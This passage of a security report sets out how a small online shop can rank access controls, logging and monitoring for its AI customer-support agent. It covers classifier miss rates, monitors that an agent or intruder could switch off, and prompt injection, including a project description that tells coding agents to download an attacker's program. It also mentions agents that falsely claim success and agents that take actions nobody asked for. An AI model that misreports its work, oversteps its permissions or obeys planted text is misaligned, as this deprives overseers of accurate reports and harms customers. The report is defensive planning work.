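These rates also change with the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate trial of the same classifier on 253 actions, in tasks that deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The classifier missed 81% of the unauthorised actions and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. The two results don't conflict. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to, and the trial's cases were designed to make that judgement hard. A team that buys a monitor should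 ask for its rates on sessions like its own, and measure them itself for a few weeks before letting its alerts wake anyone.

### Before the action or afterwards

Checking an action before it happens can prevent harm, but it makes every customer wait and sometimes blocks legitimate work. Reviewing it afterwards delays nobody, but can only prevent a repeat. The choice should depend on whether the shop can undo the action. The shop should check emails before sending them because it can't recall them, but it can review notes on orders afterwards because engineers can correct a wrong one the next morning.

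Restricting the check to irreversible actions also avoids most false alerts. If a classifier as accurate as Anthropic's checked all 20,000 daily tool calls, it would wrongly block 80. If it checked only the 200 or so refunds, it would wrongly block about one a day. Support staff could approve that refund in two minutes, and the customer would get the money slightly later.

People are not obviously better than a classifier at catching dangerous commands. According to Hyrax, a website for software developers, Anthropic published a study in August 2026 in which human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 937. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has a product to promote, and its testers did much worse than the people in Yan's experiment, who stopped around three in five of the unrequested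 actions. But the decline over a session is the kind of fatigue that Yan's single simulated day was too short to measure. Anthropic made the classifier the default on several plans that month. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, it uses a small number of extra tokens per tool call.

A blocked action doesn't have to trigger an alert. Anthropic returns the refusal to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds an acceptable way to finish the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and calls a person, or ends the program if nobody is available. The shop could copy this with little extra work, because its gateway already counts refusals.

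For everything else, later review is enough, provided it happens on a schedule. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports that people took between 13 hours and 60 days to notice past failures in one agent system. The system's developer added an automatic check that runs every day at 06:30, which limits the delay to 24 hours for any failure the check can detect. The check raised no alerts in its first 12 days of live use, so its accuracy in live use is still unknown.

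Random samples are good for finding common faults but nearly useless for rare attacks. If an engineer reads 20 sessions a week, a fault that affects one session in 50 has about an 80% chance of appearing in the sample within a month. An attack that occurs in one session in 10,000 would appear in the sample about once every ten years.

A simple statistical filter can choose a better sample. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for sessions in which an agent claims success without having done the task. A program that scores the words in a session found 72% of these when allowed to flag a tenth of all sessions for review, compared with 13% for the best AI judge. Half of the program's flags were false. The shop could use such a filter to choose which 20 sessions to read, but reviewing a tenth of its traffic would mean reading 200 sessions a day, which is far too many.

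### A plan for two engineers

Given the alert calculation, a small team needs rules that cover important actions and almost never match harmless sessions. Each rule also needs an automatic response for the hours when nobody is at work. The shop could start with five such rules.

| Event | Automatic response | Who looks |
|---|---|---|
| Payment with no matching gateway record | Block refunds at the payment company | Engineer, at once |
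| Refund request after a refusal in the same conversation | Hold the payment | Support staff, next working day |
| Three refusals in one conversation | End the session and pass the case to staff | Support staff, next working day |
| Change to a limit, permission or monitor setting | None | Engineer, same day |
| No new records while customers are writing | Pause refunds | Engineer, at once |

These rules cover a stolen payment key, some prompt injections, some uninstructed actions and tampering with the controls. They won't catch a fraudster who claims one broken kettle a month. The second rule will also match when the agent misreads a price, which isn't an attack but is still useful to know about.

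The costs below are guesses, as before.

| Task | Engineers' days, first year |
|---|---|
| Write and adjust the five rules | 3 |
| Make the gateway hold suspicious refunds | 2 |
| Build and rehearse containment | 4 |
| Read alerts and a weekly sample | 9 |

Nine days of reading a year is about 83 minutes a week, enough for four alerts at 15 minutes each and 20 sampled sessions at one minute each. Four alerts in 14,000 weekly sessions is a rate of about 0.03%. The engineers should therefore adjust any rule that sends them more than four alerts a week, or pass its alerts to support staff. They don't have time to handle alerts from a second model that reads every session, since even at a false positive rate of 0.1% those alerts would take 25 days a year to read.

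### Protecting the monitor

A monitor that an agent or intruder can switch off gives false reassurance. The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 therefore divide detection into two tasks: monitoring for unexpected activity, and validating and securing the monitors. They also call for people and AI systems to test the controls by attacking them before anyone relies on them. The agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that only deploy such agents.

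*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies recommend monitoring tools outside the agent's environment and warn against relying solely on AI systems to watch other AI systems. However, the president of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI monitors in their test environments because there is so much data to read. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents in 2026.

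The shop's five rules are ordinary code, so they don't share a language model's weaknesses, but they can still fail silently when someone renames a field in the log. The shop can catch this by triggering each rule on purpose once a week with a test customer and checking that the alert arrives. If it later adds a model as a monitor, it should keep the model's version and instructions fixed and rerun its tests before changing either, as Li and colleagues do.

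### Containment

Saul lists five ways to contain a component: revoke its access, roll it back to an earlier version, isolate it, disable it, or fall back to another way of doing the work. Each can interrupt something the business needs.

| Action | At the shop | Damage it can cause | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one tool | The gateway refuses new refunds | About eight customers an hour wait for money | Anyone on duty, or a rule |
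| Disable the agent and fall back to staff | Staff answer all customers | About 83 conversations an hour join the queue | Either engineer |
| Revoke a key | The payment company rejects the agent's key | Any other program with the same key stops | Either engineer |
| Isolate the agent | The network blocks its connections | Unfinished jobs may leave conflicting records | Either engineer |
| Roll back | The shop restores last week's model, instructions or order data | Services that rely on the newer version may fail, and restored data omits a week of real orders | The owner, on an engineer's advice |

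The permissions in the last column follow Saul's advice to base authority on harm to the business as well as technical severity. Saul also recommends working out the harm from doing nothing, which people tend to forget when they worry about an interruption.

A rough calculation shows why a rule may pause refunds without human approval. Suppose each delayed refund costs the shop £2 in staff time and goodwill, so that an hour's pause costs about £17, and a real fault causes 30 wrongful refunds of £35 each per hour, or £1,050. The pause is then worthwhile if the alert has more than a 1.6% chance of being real. That justifies pausing on an alert from the monitor with 8% precision, but not from the one with 0.9%. Disabling the whole agent costs more, so it needs stronger evidence.

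The shop can cause a double refund if it pauses the agent at the wrong moment. The gateway can avoid this by refusing new refund requests while it waits for the payment company to answer the ones already sent. Engineers should then compare the shop's records with the payment company's before they restart anything.

Attackers' use of AI has made slow approval more dangerous. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert that the US cybersecurity agency emailed on 1 December, describes numerous intrusions in which attackers used AI agents to work faster and against more targets. CISA tells organisations to name the people who may contain an incident, and to approve and test their actions in advance. It also advises watching for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. The alert concerns attackers' agents, not a company's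 own, but a shop whose agent makes 830 tool calls an hour has the same reason to approve containment actions in advance.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend similar preparation for agents that go wrong by themselves: mechanisms to block or terminate them quickly, automatic responses to defined scenarios, a severity scale, and drills. Their recommendations also cover near-misses, which are events that did no harm but created a foreseeable risk of it. At the shop, a near-miss might be a night when the agent repeatedly tried to refund customers who had asked only for a delivery date, and the gateway blocked every attempt.

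Restarting an agent deserves more caution than stopping it. The practices include verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work and, Johnson reports, involving executives in decisions to pause or restart. The shop doesn't need an executive to pause refunds at 02:14, but the owner should approve the restart after an engineer has explained what failed and what has changed.

### The argument for monitoring first

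A team writing permissions can't foresee every misuse of legitimate access. The £85 refund broke none of the shop's rules, and neither would a refund to a customer who lied about a kettle. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that developers cannot yet guarantee how their agents will behave, so it is more important to monitor them in use. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that nobody can contain or control what they can't see. On this view, a team that starts with permissions is protected only against the failures it has already thought of.

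The argument is right about the limits of permissions, but it doesn't show that a small team should start with monitoring. Monitoring takes work every day, whereas most permissions only need to be set up once. Narrowing the agent's tools takes an estimated five days, while reading the alerts from even the better monitor takes 25 days every year. Monitoring is also slower, because a payment limit applies before the money leaves and an alert usually arrives afterwards. The monitor in the alert calculation is good by published standards, but it would still miss about seven of the shop's 73 attacks a year. AISI's primer acknowledges that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

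Some monitoring takes so little work that it can come first anyway. Many payment companies can email a merchant when refunds exceed a set number in an hour, and the shop could switch that on in an afternoon, before it has built a gateway. The five rules can follow as soon as the gateway starts logging.

Permissions prevent less when nobody can predict an agent's work, as with a general office assistant that has access to everyone's files. A company that insists on running such an agent should give monitoring higher priority and pay people to read the alerts.

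## Calculating the order under a fixed budget

To choose between access controls, logs and monitoring, a team has to measure them on one scale, usually money lost per year. The calculation fits in a small spreadsheet. Its inputs are guesses, but the team can check which ones change the answer.

### Expected loss, residual loss and benefit per day

Expected yearly loss is the cost of one event multiplied by the number of events expected in a year. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (2025) calls this annual loss expectancy and applies it to AI. The number of events can be a fraction. If the example shop expects a thief to steal one of its keys every five years, at a cost of $1 million, its expected yearly loss from stolen credentials is $200,000. (This example is in US dollars, like the published breach figures.)

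The figures for the shop's other two losses are also invented. Prompt injection costs it $300,000 a year, from 73 attacks averaging about $4,100. Most of these attacks cost little, but a few expose customer records. Agent error, which includes uninstructed actions, costs $100,000 a year, because one session in 365 goes wrong and each failure costs $50. Excessive permissions are not counted as a separate loss because narrowing them is one of the controls and reduces the other losses.

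Residual loss is the yearly loss still expected after the chosen controls are in place. Each control removes a share of whatever the others have left. If *L* is the expected loss from one kind of harm, and *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the shares that the controls remove, then

residual loss = *L* × (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × …

The team adds up the results for all kinds of harm. Suppose narrow permissions remove 60% of the loss from prompt injection and human approval removes 40%. Permissions cut the $300,000 to $120,000, and approval cuts that to $72,000. Adding the two percentages would wrongly suggest that the loss disappears.

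The benefit per staff day compares controls of different sizes:

benefit per day = (residual loss without the control − residual loss with it) / days the control takes

The answer depends on which controls are already in place, so the team has to recalculate it after every choice.

### The shop's order

The table shows six possible projects for the shop's 60 days. The projects combine the tasks estimated earlier into larger pieces, with the days rounded. The five projects other than the AI monitor still take 60 days in total, and all six would take 90.

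| Control | Days | Stolen credential ($200,000) | Prompt injection ($300,000) | Agent error ($100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | 15 | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Short-lived credentials | 10 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Human approval | 10 | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Central log | 10 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Alert rules with a stop switch | 15 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| AI monitor | 30 | 20% | 40% | 30% |

The alert rules and the AI monitor both read the log, so neither has any effect until the log exists. It therefore makes sense to treat the log and the alert rules as a single item that takes 25 days.

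Narrow permissions would save $80,000 on stolen credentials, $180,000 on prompt injection and $50,000 on agent error. That is $310,000 for 15 days of work, or about $20,700 a day. Approval would save $18,000 per day of work, short-lived credentials $12,000, the log with alert rules $8,000, and the log with an AI monitor $5,300. The shop therefore starts with permissions, recalculates the savings from the remaining controls, and repeats this until it runs out of days.

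| Step | Control | Days | Saving | Saving per day | Residual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0 | – | – | $600,000 |
| 1 | Narrow permissions | 15 | $310,000 | $20,700 | $290,000 |
| 2 | Human approval | 10 | $80,000 | $8,000 | $210,000 |
| 3 | Short-lived credentials | 10 | $65,000 | $6,500 | $145,000 |
| 4 | Log with alert rules | 25 | $49,000 | $1,900 | $97,000 |

The log and alert rules together remove 33.5% of whatever loss remains when the shop buys them. They would save $201,000 if the shop bought them first, but they save only about $49,000 for the same work when it buys them last, because the remaining loss has fallen to $145,000 by the fourth step.

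The order matters even though all five projects fit into the year, because losses continue while the engineers work. If the engineers spread their 60 days evenly over the year and follow the order in the table, the shop loses about $292,000 that year. If they start with the log and alert rules, and then add credentials, approval and permissions, it loses about $414,000. The residual loss at the end is $97,000 either way.

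The calculation undervalues logging because it counts only prevented losses. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, point out that an organisation can't know what its controls are worth if it can't reconstruct what its agents did. Switching on existing logs, which takes one day, should still come first because next year's estimates depend on those records.

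### Why a list of separate scores can mislead

Suppose the shop scored each control once, by the loss it would remove on its own. Permissions would come first at $310,000, then the AI monitor at $190,000, then approval and alert rules at $180,000 each. Working down this list, the shop might choose permissions, the monitor and approval, which take 55 days. The monitor would have no log to read, so the residual loss would be $210,000, more than twice the lowest loss the shop could have achieved.

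In *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Security Control Selection*, Léveillé and Jaskolka (2024) avoid this mistake by first generating only the combinations in which every control has what it needs. They then compare these under a set budget and against the attackers the organisation expects. The shop can do this by hand because six controls give only 64 combinations. A large organisation choosing from a standard catalogue of hundreds of controls needs software, which *A Scalable Game-Theoretic Approach for Selecting Security Controls from Standardized Catalogues* (2025) aims to supply.

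Overlap is harder to handle than dependency because it varies with the kind of attack. Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate this with invented detection rates for an assistant that answers questions from company documents. If the model refuses 60% of direct injections, an input filter stops 70% of the rest and an output filter stops half of what remains, 6% of the injections succeed. When the attacker's text is in a retrieved document, the input filter can't inspect it, so adding that filter cuts the success rate only from 80% to 76%. Neither filter stops a user from retrieving a document they have no right to see; only access control on the documents does.

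*Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026) gives a small example with four controls and several routes to a database, where the defender can afford two controls. The best pair leaves out at least one of the two controls with the highest individual scores. An attacker takes the easiest route left open, so two strong controls on the same route can be worth less than one on each of two routes.

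Malacaria and Zhang also asked language models to choose and judge sets of controls. The models often came close to the calculated optimum when they had an explicit map of the attack routes. But small changes in wording could change their rankings substantially, and labelling a poor set "optimal" made them rate it much higher. A team that asks a model for an order should check the answer with the arithmetic.

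Mathematicians call this kind of choice a knapsack problem, after the task of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues, 2015) applies it to small and medium-sized firms with fixed security budgets. In this version, a firm installs each control at one of several levels or leaves it out. At the shop, limiting only refunds and email would be a lower level of the narrow permissions control.

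Fielder and colleagues also count indirect costs, such as slower work and staff working around a control. The shop's table leaves these out. If approval delays cost the shop $30,000 a year in lost goodwill, the net saving from approval at step 2 falls from $80,000 to $50,000, so short-lived credentials should come before approval.

### The order reverses when permissions can't be narrowed

Suppose the shop has only 35 days. The best set is permissions, approval and short-lived credentials, which use all 35 and leave a residual loss of $145,000. The shop postpones the log and alert rules.

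Now suppose it can't narrow permissions at all, perhaps because the agent has become a general office assistant. These are the leading options for 35 days:

| Set | Days | Residual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, log, alert rules | 35 | $279,000 |
| Approval, credentials, log | 30 | $296,000 |
| Approval, credentials | 20 | $312,000 |
| Credentials, log, alert rules | 35 | $319,000 |

The best set now includes monitoring instead of short-lived credentials. A shop choosing by benefit per day would not have found this set. After approval, it would choose credentials next, because they save $10,800 for each day spent on them, compared with $5,600 for the log and alert rules together. That would leave 15 days, too few for both the log and the alert rules. A team should therefore use benefit per day to draft an order, then compare whole sets that fit the budget.

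If the shop has 60 days and cannot narrow permissions, the best set includes even the AI monitor. Approval, credentials, the log and the monitor leave $197,000 in expected losses, compared with $207,000 if alert rules replace the monitor. The monitor takes 15 more days than the alert rules, not counting time spent reading alerts.

### How much to spend in total

A fixed budget may be the wrong size. The standard model for this question comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They consider a firm that protects one set of information against one threat. *L* is the potential loss, already multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. The vulnerability *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more, and *S*(*z*, *v*) is that chance after it spends *z*. The expected net benefit is then

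[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*.

The firm should keep spending until the next dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of the function *S*, Gordon and Loeb proved that this amount is always less than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss *vL*, and it is often much less. In one of their examples, *S* = *v* / (0.00001*z* + 1) and *L* is $400,000. If every attack would succeed without this spending, the firm should spend $100,000, or 25% of the expected loss. If only half would succeed, it should spend about $41,000, or 21% of the smaller expected loss.

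They also found that the most vulnerable asset isn't always the best place to spend. In their second family of functions, very exposed information is so expensive to protect that the firm does better to concentrate on assets of middling vulnerability. With a $400,000 potential loss and one setting of the function, spending is worthwhile only when vulnerability is between roughly 10% and 70%. Similarly, more work on permissions would achieve little for an office assistant whose permissions nobody can narrow.

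Darapaneni and colleagues apply the 37% ceiling to agents. They advise adding up the expected harm over all of an agent's actions and spending no more than about a third of the total on controls. If an engineer's day costs the shop $600, its 60-day budget comes to $36,000, or 6% of the $600,000 expected loss. That is far below the ceiling, but the ceiling is only an upper limit, and a better test is whether the last purchase saves more than it costs. The log and alert rules cost $15,000 in staff time and save $49,000 a year, so if the loss estimates are right, the shop's budget is probably too small.

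The 37% rule doesn't hold for every kind of security spending. *SECAdvisor* (2023) mentions a published counterexample. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), Baryshnikov and Lelarge independently proved that the rule holds if *S* is log-convex in spending. Roughly, this means that no dollar cuts the remaining risk by a larger percentage than the dollar before it. The shop's log breaks that condition because ten days on the log remove 5% of each loss, while the next 15 days, on alert rules, remove 30% of the rest. Gordon and Loeb assumed that spending has no such lumps. The University of Maryland (2007), where both worked, reports that empirical tests have at least partially confirmed their model.

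Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, extends the model to AI and separates two effects that matter for the order. Access boundaries and containment design determine how much damage a breach can do, while monitoring, detection and other ongoing security work reduce the chance of a breach. Let *k* be the potential damage per unit of AI deployed, in Choi's scaled units. When *k* is above 1, the firm does best to spend √*k* − 1 per unit on ongoing security, and its remaining expected loss is √*k*.

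At *k* = 4, the firm spends 1 and still expects to lose 2, a total burden of 3. If better access boundaries cut the potential damage to *k* = 1, the firm spends nothing on AI-specific running security and expects to lose 1. This supports restricting access early, but Choi's basic model takes access boundaries as inherited from earlier years and leaves out the cost of improving them, so it can't show that 15 days on permissions are worth more than 15 days on alerts.

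### How the inputs change with the deployment

The shop's percentages won't suit every deployment. A team can adjust its estimates using the six inputs on which Dutta and Moharir score agents: the agent's autonomy, its riskiest tool, the sensitivity of its data, its exposure to outsiders, how long it keeps memories, and governance weaknesses such as missing approval steps.

| Deployment | Change in the losses | Change in the controls |
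|---|---|---|
| Purchased chat service | Little direct harm from actions, more from exposed company data and wrong answers that staff rely on | The supplier controls the model and many of the logs |
| Coding agent | More from prompt injection, because the agent can run code | Frequent prompts weaken approval, and sandboxing makes up most of the permission work |
| Self-hosted model | More from server flaws and tampered model files | The team can log everything, but server maintenance uses up days |

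When a purchased chat service has no tools, a person takes every action, so the shop's form of approval adds little. Choi notes that narrow tools working on restricted data add little to a firm's exposure. The main jobs are managing logins and deciding which company files the service may read, which may take only a few days. If the supplier won't export its logs, the buyer may lose the log, the alert rules and the AI monitor.

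A coding agent that follows planted text may run an attacker's program. *SoK* gives an example in which a Python project's description tells AI systems to download one. Coding agents also produce many approval requests, which people are poor at judging. If approval removes only 10% of each loss, it drops from second place to last in the shop's order, behind permissions, short-lived credentials, and the log with alert rules, in that order.

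A self-hosted model gives the deployer the most control, but Darapaneni and colleagues point out that the deployer must also run the servers and keep the model's safety training intact. If that work takes 25 of the 60 days, the team has 35 left and, as in the earlier 35-day case, the log and alert rules have to wait. The team should still set aside time for basic logging, which is easier on its own servers than on a supplier's. Organisations can also use a supplier's model alongside their own and send only sensitive requests to their own.

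### What if the numbers are wrong?

Nobody knows the shop's percentages. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) notes that established risk standards don't prescribe a single method for estimating the frequency or size of losses. Gordon and Loeb acknowledged that no simple procedure exists for finding the probabilities, and Malacaria and Zhang say that the effectiveness of controls can't be observed exactly. Multiplying guesses can produce a precise-looking answer that little evidence supports.

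A team can respond by using ranges. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) turns experts' estimates into probability distributions, draws thousands of random values from them and reports the spread of results. The shop can learn a lot from a simpler test. The five chosen controls leave a residual loss of $277,000 if every control is half as effective as the table assumes, and about $15,000 if every control is one and a half times as effective. The $97,000 estimate therefore deserves little trust, but the same five controls are the best set in both cases.

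The best 60-day set is the same whatever the three loss estimates are. The five chosen controls leave 14% of the loss from stolen credentials, 16% from prompt injection and 20% from agent error, and no other set within the 60-day budget leaves less of any of the three. The shop could be wrong by a factor of ten about any of these losses and still make the same choice, as long as the percentages in the table are roughly right.

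A break-even value shows how wrong an estimate has to be before the decision changes. Each row below changes one estimate and keeps the others fixed.

| Change in the decision | Estimate used | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions drop out of the best 35-day set | They remove 40%, 60% and 50% | They remove about a fifth as much |
| Alert rules enter the best 35-day set | They remove 30% of each loss | 64% |
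| AI monitor enters the best 60-day set | It removes 20% to 40% | 65% of each loss |
| Credentials come before approval | Injection costs $300,000 | $250,000 |
| Log and alert rules stop paying for themselves in the first year | All losses total $600,000 | $185,000 |

The case for permissions is strong, but approval and credentials are close enough that either could reasonably go before the other. The shop should spend most of its effort testing whether the new permissions work, and little of it debating whether injection costs $250,000 or $300,000.

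The assumption that shares multiply also needs checking, because it treats controls as independent when they may fail together. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that the same input can fool two safeguards built on the same model family, and that two filters can both miss an attack in a language neither handles well. At the shop, adding approval after permissions saves $80,000 if the two controls are independent. It saves nothing if approvers catch only what the permission checks already block, and $180,000 if they catch only cases the checks miss.

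#### Rare, large losses

An expected loss of $200,000 a year can mean $200,000 every year, or nothing for four years and $1 million in the fifth. The formula treats these as equal, but a small company might not survive the $1 million loss. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses from their model for this reason.

Some methods therefore report the loss in a bad year as well as the average yearly loss. In a simulated example in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025), the loss from a manipulated ranking system averages $55,884 a year and is $81,589 in a bad year, about 1.5 times the average. For the shop's stolen key, the bad-year loss is five times the average. Attacks may also come in clusters, and *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the basic model to include this clustering.

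The shop can give extra weight to a loss it couldn't absorb. If it counts the loss from stolen credentials as more than $227,000 a year, short-lived credentials move ahead of approval, but they move ahead of permissions only above $460,000. An owner who fears a ruinous theft has good reason to put credentials second, but would need to more than double the estimate to put them first.

#### Attackers who adapt

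The calculation assumes that attackers will keep behaving as before, but a real attacker may switch to whatever the organisation has neglected. *Optimizing Investments in Cyber Hygiene for Protecting Healthcare Users* (2020) acknowledges that its knapsack step ignores attackers' behaviour, although an earlier step models it.

The shop can test this against a worst case. Suppose the attackers behind the stolen credentials and the prompt injections, who cause $500,000 of the losses, all switch to whichever of the two routes is less well defended. With the five chosen controls, that route is prompt injection, and the residual loss rises only from $97,000 to $100,000 because the two defences are almost equally strong. The 35-day plan of approval, log and alert rules lacks narrow permissions and does much worse. Its residual loss rises from $279,000 to $339,000, barely better than the $342,000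 for approval, credentials and the log. The team should therefore run this test before committing to a plan that leaves one route much less well defended than another.

Attackers may also respond to defences by giving up or trying harder. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a defender who can pay to find flaws early, to repair them after an attack, or both. The attacker sees this choice and decides how much effort to put into searching for a way in. Depending on the costs, the defender's best choice may be to fund both, one or neither. In the paper's numerical experiments, faster repair can shorten a compromise without making it less likely, much as the shop's stop switch does. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) finds that when attackers invest in response to defences, they weaken those defences and raise the best level of defensive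 spending, which is another reason to treat the 37% ceiling with caution.

#### Yearly upkeep

The table counts only first-year days, which favours controls that need constant attention. Suppose permissions take three days a year to maintain, while the log and alert rules take 11, mostly for reading alerts and sampled sessions. Over three years, permissions need 21 days in total and the log and alert rules need 47. If we treat each as the shop's first control, the benefit per day of work rises from $20,700 to $44,300 for permissions, but only from $8,000 to $12,800 for the log and alert rules.

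Permissions need maintenance because every new tool or longer memory can add attacks. Majumdar and Chavan prove that repeated testing and repair will eventually cover a fixed set of attacks, but only if later updates preserve earlier repairs. If the set keeps growing, some attack may always remain uncovered, so the shop should set aside time to review permissions whenever it changes the agent.

Approval has a running cost in support staff's time. Darapaneni and colleagues give a formula for how much to review. If *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of one review, *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed action and *β* the rate at which unreviewed errors spread, the cost per action is

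*c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*).

When *h* is greater than *c*, the cheapest policy is to review everything. With *β* at 1.5 and *h* at 30% of *c*, the cheapest policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. Nobody has measured *β*, so the shop might start by ignoring it and comparing *h* with *c* for each refund. If a two-minute check costs $1 and one refund in 100 is wrong, checking saves money on average for refunds above $100.

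The AI monitor needs the most upkeep of the six controls. Added after the other five, it would save about $31,000 a year, or about $93,000 over three years. It takes 30 days to build, and reading the alerts from a good monitor takes about 25 days a year. That comes to 105 days over three years, or $63,000 at $600 a day. The monitor therefore saves money overall only if the model's fees stay below about $10,000 a year, which probably rules out having it read every conversation in full. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) counts similar costs for language models in security teams, including the time staff spend checking outputs and redoing failed tasks, and finds most configurations unprofitable at current prices.

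## How published guidance ranks the controls

A team with two engineers may not trust its loss estimates enough to rank controls by calculation. It could follow a published list instead, but few lists rank access controls, logs and monitoring. The most detailed attempt for AI is a December 2025 draft from the US agency NIST, which gave every security outcome a priority level. NIST now prefers to remove the levels.

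### The three levels in NIST's draft profile

NIST publishes a general Cybersecurity Framework of 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve, such as managing credentials or keeping logs. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, applies the framework to AI and considers each outcome for three purposes. "Secure" means protecting an organisation's own AI systems, "Defend" means using AI for cyber defence, and "Thwart" means resisting attackers who use AI. The example shop wants to protect its support agent, so it would mainly read the entries for Secure.

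Level 1, or high priority, covers the outcomes an organisation should usually address first with the resources it has. Level 2, or moderate priority, comes next. Level 3 covers outcomes that matter but may be less urgent. Megas and colleagues call level 3 "foundational" and warn that the label does not mean low priority.

The table gives the Secure levels for permissions, logs and monitoring, with the reasons in brief.

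| Outcome | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Manage identities and credentials | 1 | AI systems may need their own accounts so that people can trace their actions |
| Limit permissions | 1 | AI systems interact in unpredictable ways and may need new policies |
| Keep log records | 1 | AI adds new things to log, such as detection thresholds |
| Monitor outside suppliers | 1 | Many organisations rent their AI |
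| Monitor software and running systems | 1 | AI can change data, and write and run code, by itself |
| Block unauthorised software | 2 | Some agents can run any code unless someone restricts them |
| Protect networks from unauthorised access | 2 | Agents may try to reach networks in ways that people and older bots don't |
| Monitor network traffic | 2 | Separate records show whether a person or an AI system caused an event |
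| Monitor staff's use of technology | 2 | Staff may share sensitive data with AI tools |
| Analyse suspicious events | 2 | Teams need to understand hostile inputs and what followed them |
| Verify identities and logins (three outcomes) | 3 | Standard practice is enough |
| Combine, assess and report event information (five outcomes) | 3 | Standard practice is enough |

The shop could not use these levels to decide whether to start with permissions, logs or monitoring, because level 1 includes some of each. It also includes staff training, configuration management, and the protection of data in storage and in use. Of the 33 outcomes in the draft's tables on protection and detection, nine are at level 1, ten at level 2 and 14 at level 3. A team with 60 days would still have to choose among the nine level 1 outcomes.

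The levels also don't reflect how difficult an outcome is to achieve, according to Megas and colleagues, so a job that takes one day can share a level with one that takes thirty. The calculation of benefit per day is meant to separate such jobs.

Megas and colleagues call the choice of levels "a subjective exercise" based on observations in the field, expert judgement or both. They drew on published research, a public workshop and three working sessions. No experiment tested whether organisations that followed the levels suffered fewer losses.

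Some levels fit poorly with the evidence described earlier. Verifying logins and identity claims is at level 3, although identity checks made a large difference in Kodathala's tests. Network restrictions are at level 2, but IBM's penetration tests suggest they should have higher priority for agents that run code. An incident response plan is at level 3, while finding the root cause of an incident is at level 1, but Saul's experience at AWS suggests the plan is more urgent than that. This evidence is too limited to prove the levels wrong, but it is reason enough for a team to adjust them.

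Reading only one column can also mislead. Keeping software up to date is at level 3 under Secure but level 1 under Thwart, because attackers can use AI to find flaws in neglected code. The shop needs both kinds of protection. Of the 33 outcomes, only keeping log records and training staff in general security are at level 1 in all three columns. That gives some support to switching on existing logs in the first week.

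### The proposal to remove the levels

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for an online session on 28 April, reports that readers found the levels unclear. They asked NIST to rename the levels, define them better, add another one and explain its method. They also asked what it means when one outcome has different levels in different columns.

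NIST offered four options at a working session. The session's slides, *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), illustrate each option with the outcome on managing identities and credentials.

| Option | What would change | Secure label in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep three levels | NIST would refine the definitions and apply them consistently | 1 |
| Add a fourth level | The new level would mark work to do before everything else | 4, apparently the new level |
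| Rate novelty instead | A label would show how far AI changes ordinary security practice | Minimal |
| Remove the levels | The reasons, advice and references would stay | None |

NIST prefers to remove them. The labels in the slides are only illustrations, but they show how much a control's rating depends on the scale. Separate identities for agents would drop from the highest priority to "minimal" if NIST rated novelty, because managing accounts is a familiar job. An engineer asking for three days to set up those identities would be worse off with that label than with no label at all.

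NIST accepted written comments until 15 May and had planned to release an initial public draft, the stage after the preliminary one, during 2026. However, the project page, now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The new title uses "super intelligence", the term that departments must use instead of "artificial intelligence" under a US executive order of 29 September 2026. The page is therefore probably no older than this autumn, and removing the levels still appears to be a preference rather than a final decision.

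On 2 December, NIST (2026) announced a revised draft of its profile for semiconductor manufacturing. The changes made in response to comments included removing "criticality tables". If those tables set priorities, their removal suggests that NIST is also moving away from ranking within a single industry, where it said in its April essay that priorities can work well.

### Whether a common ranking helps

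The argument for a common ranking is that the teams with the least expertise are the least able to work out an order themselves. If the shop's engineers had never secured an agent, a government list with permissions at the top might stop them from spending their first 30 days on an AI monitor. It might also persuade an owner who doesn't trust the engineers' estimates. NIST accepts that priorities can help organisations with limited resources decide what to address first.

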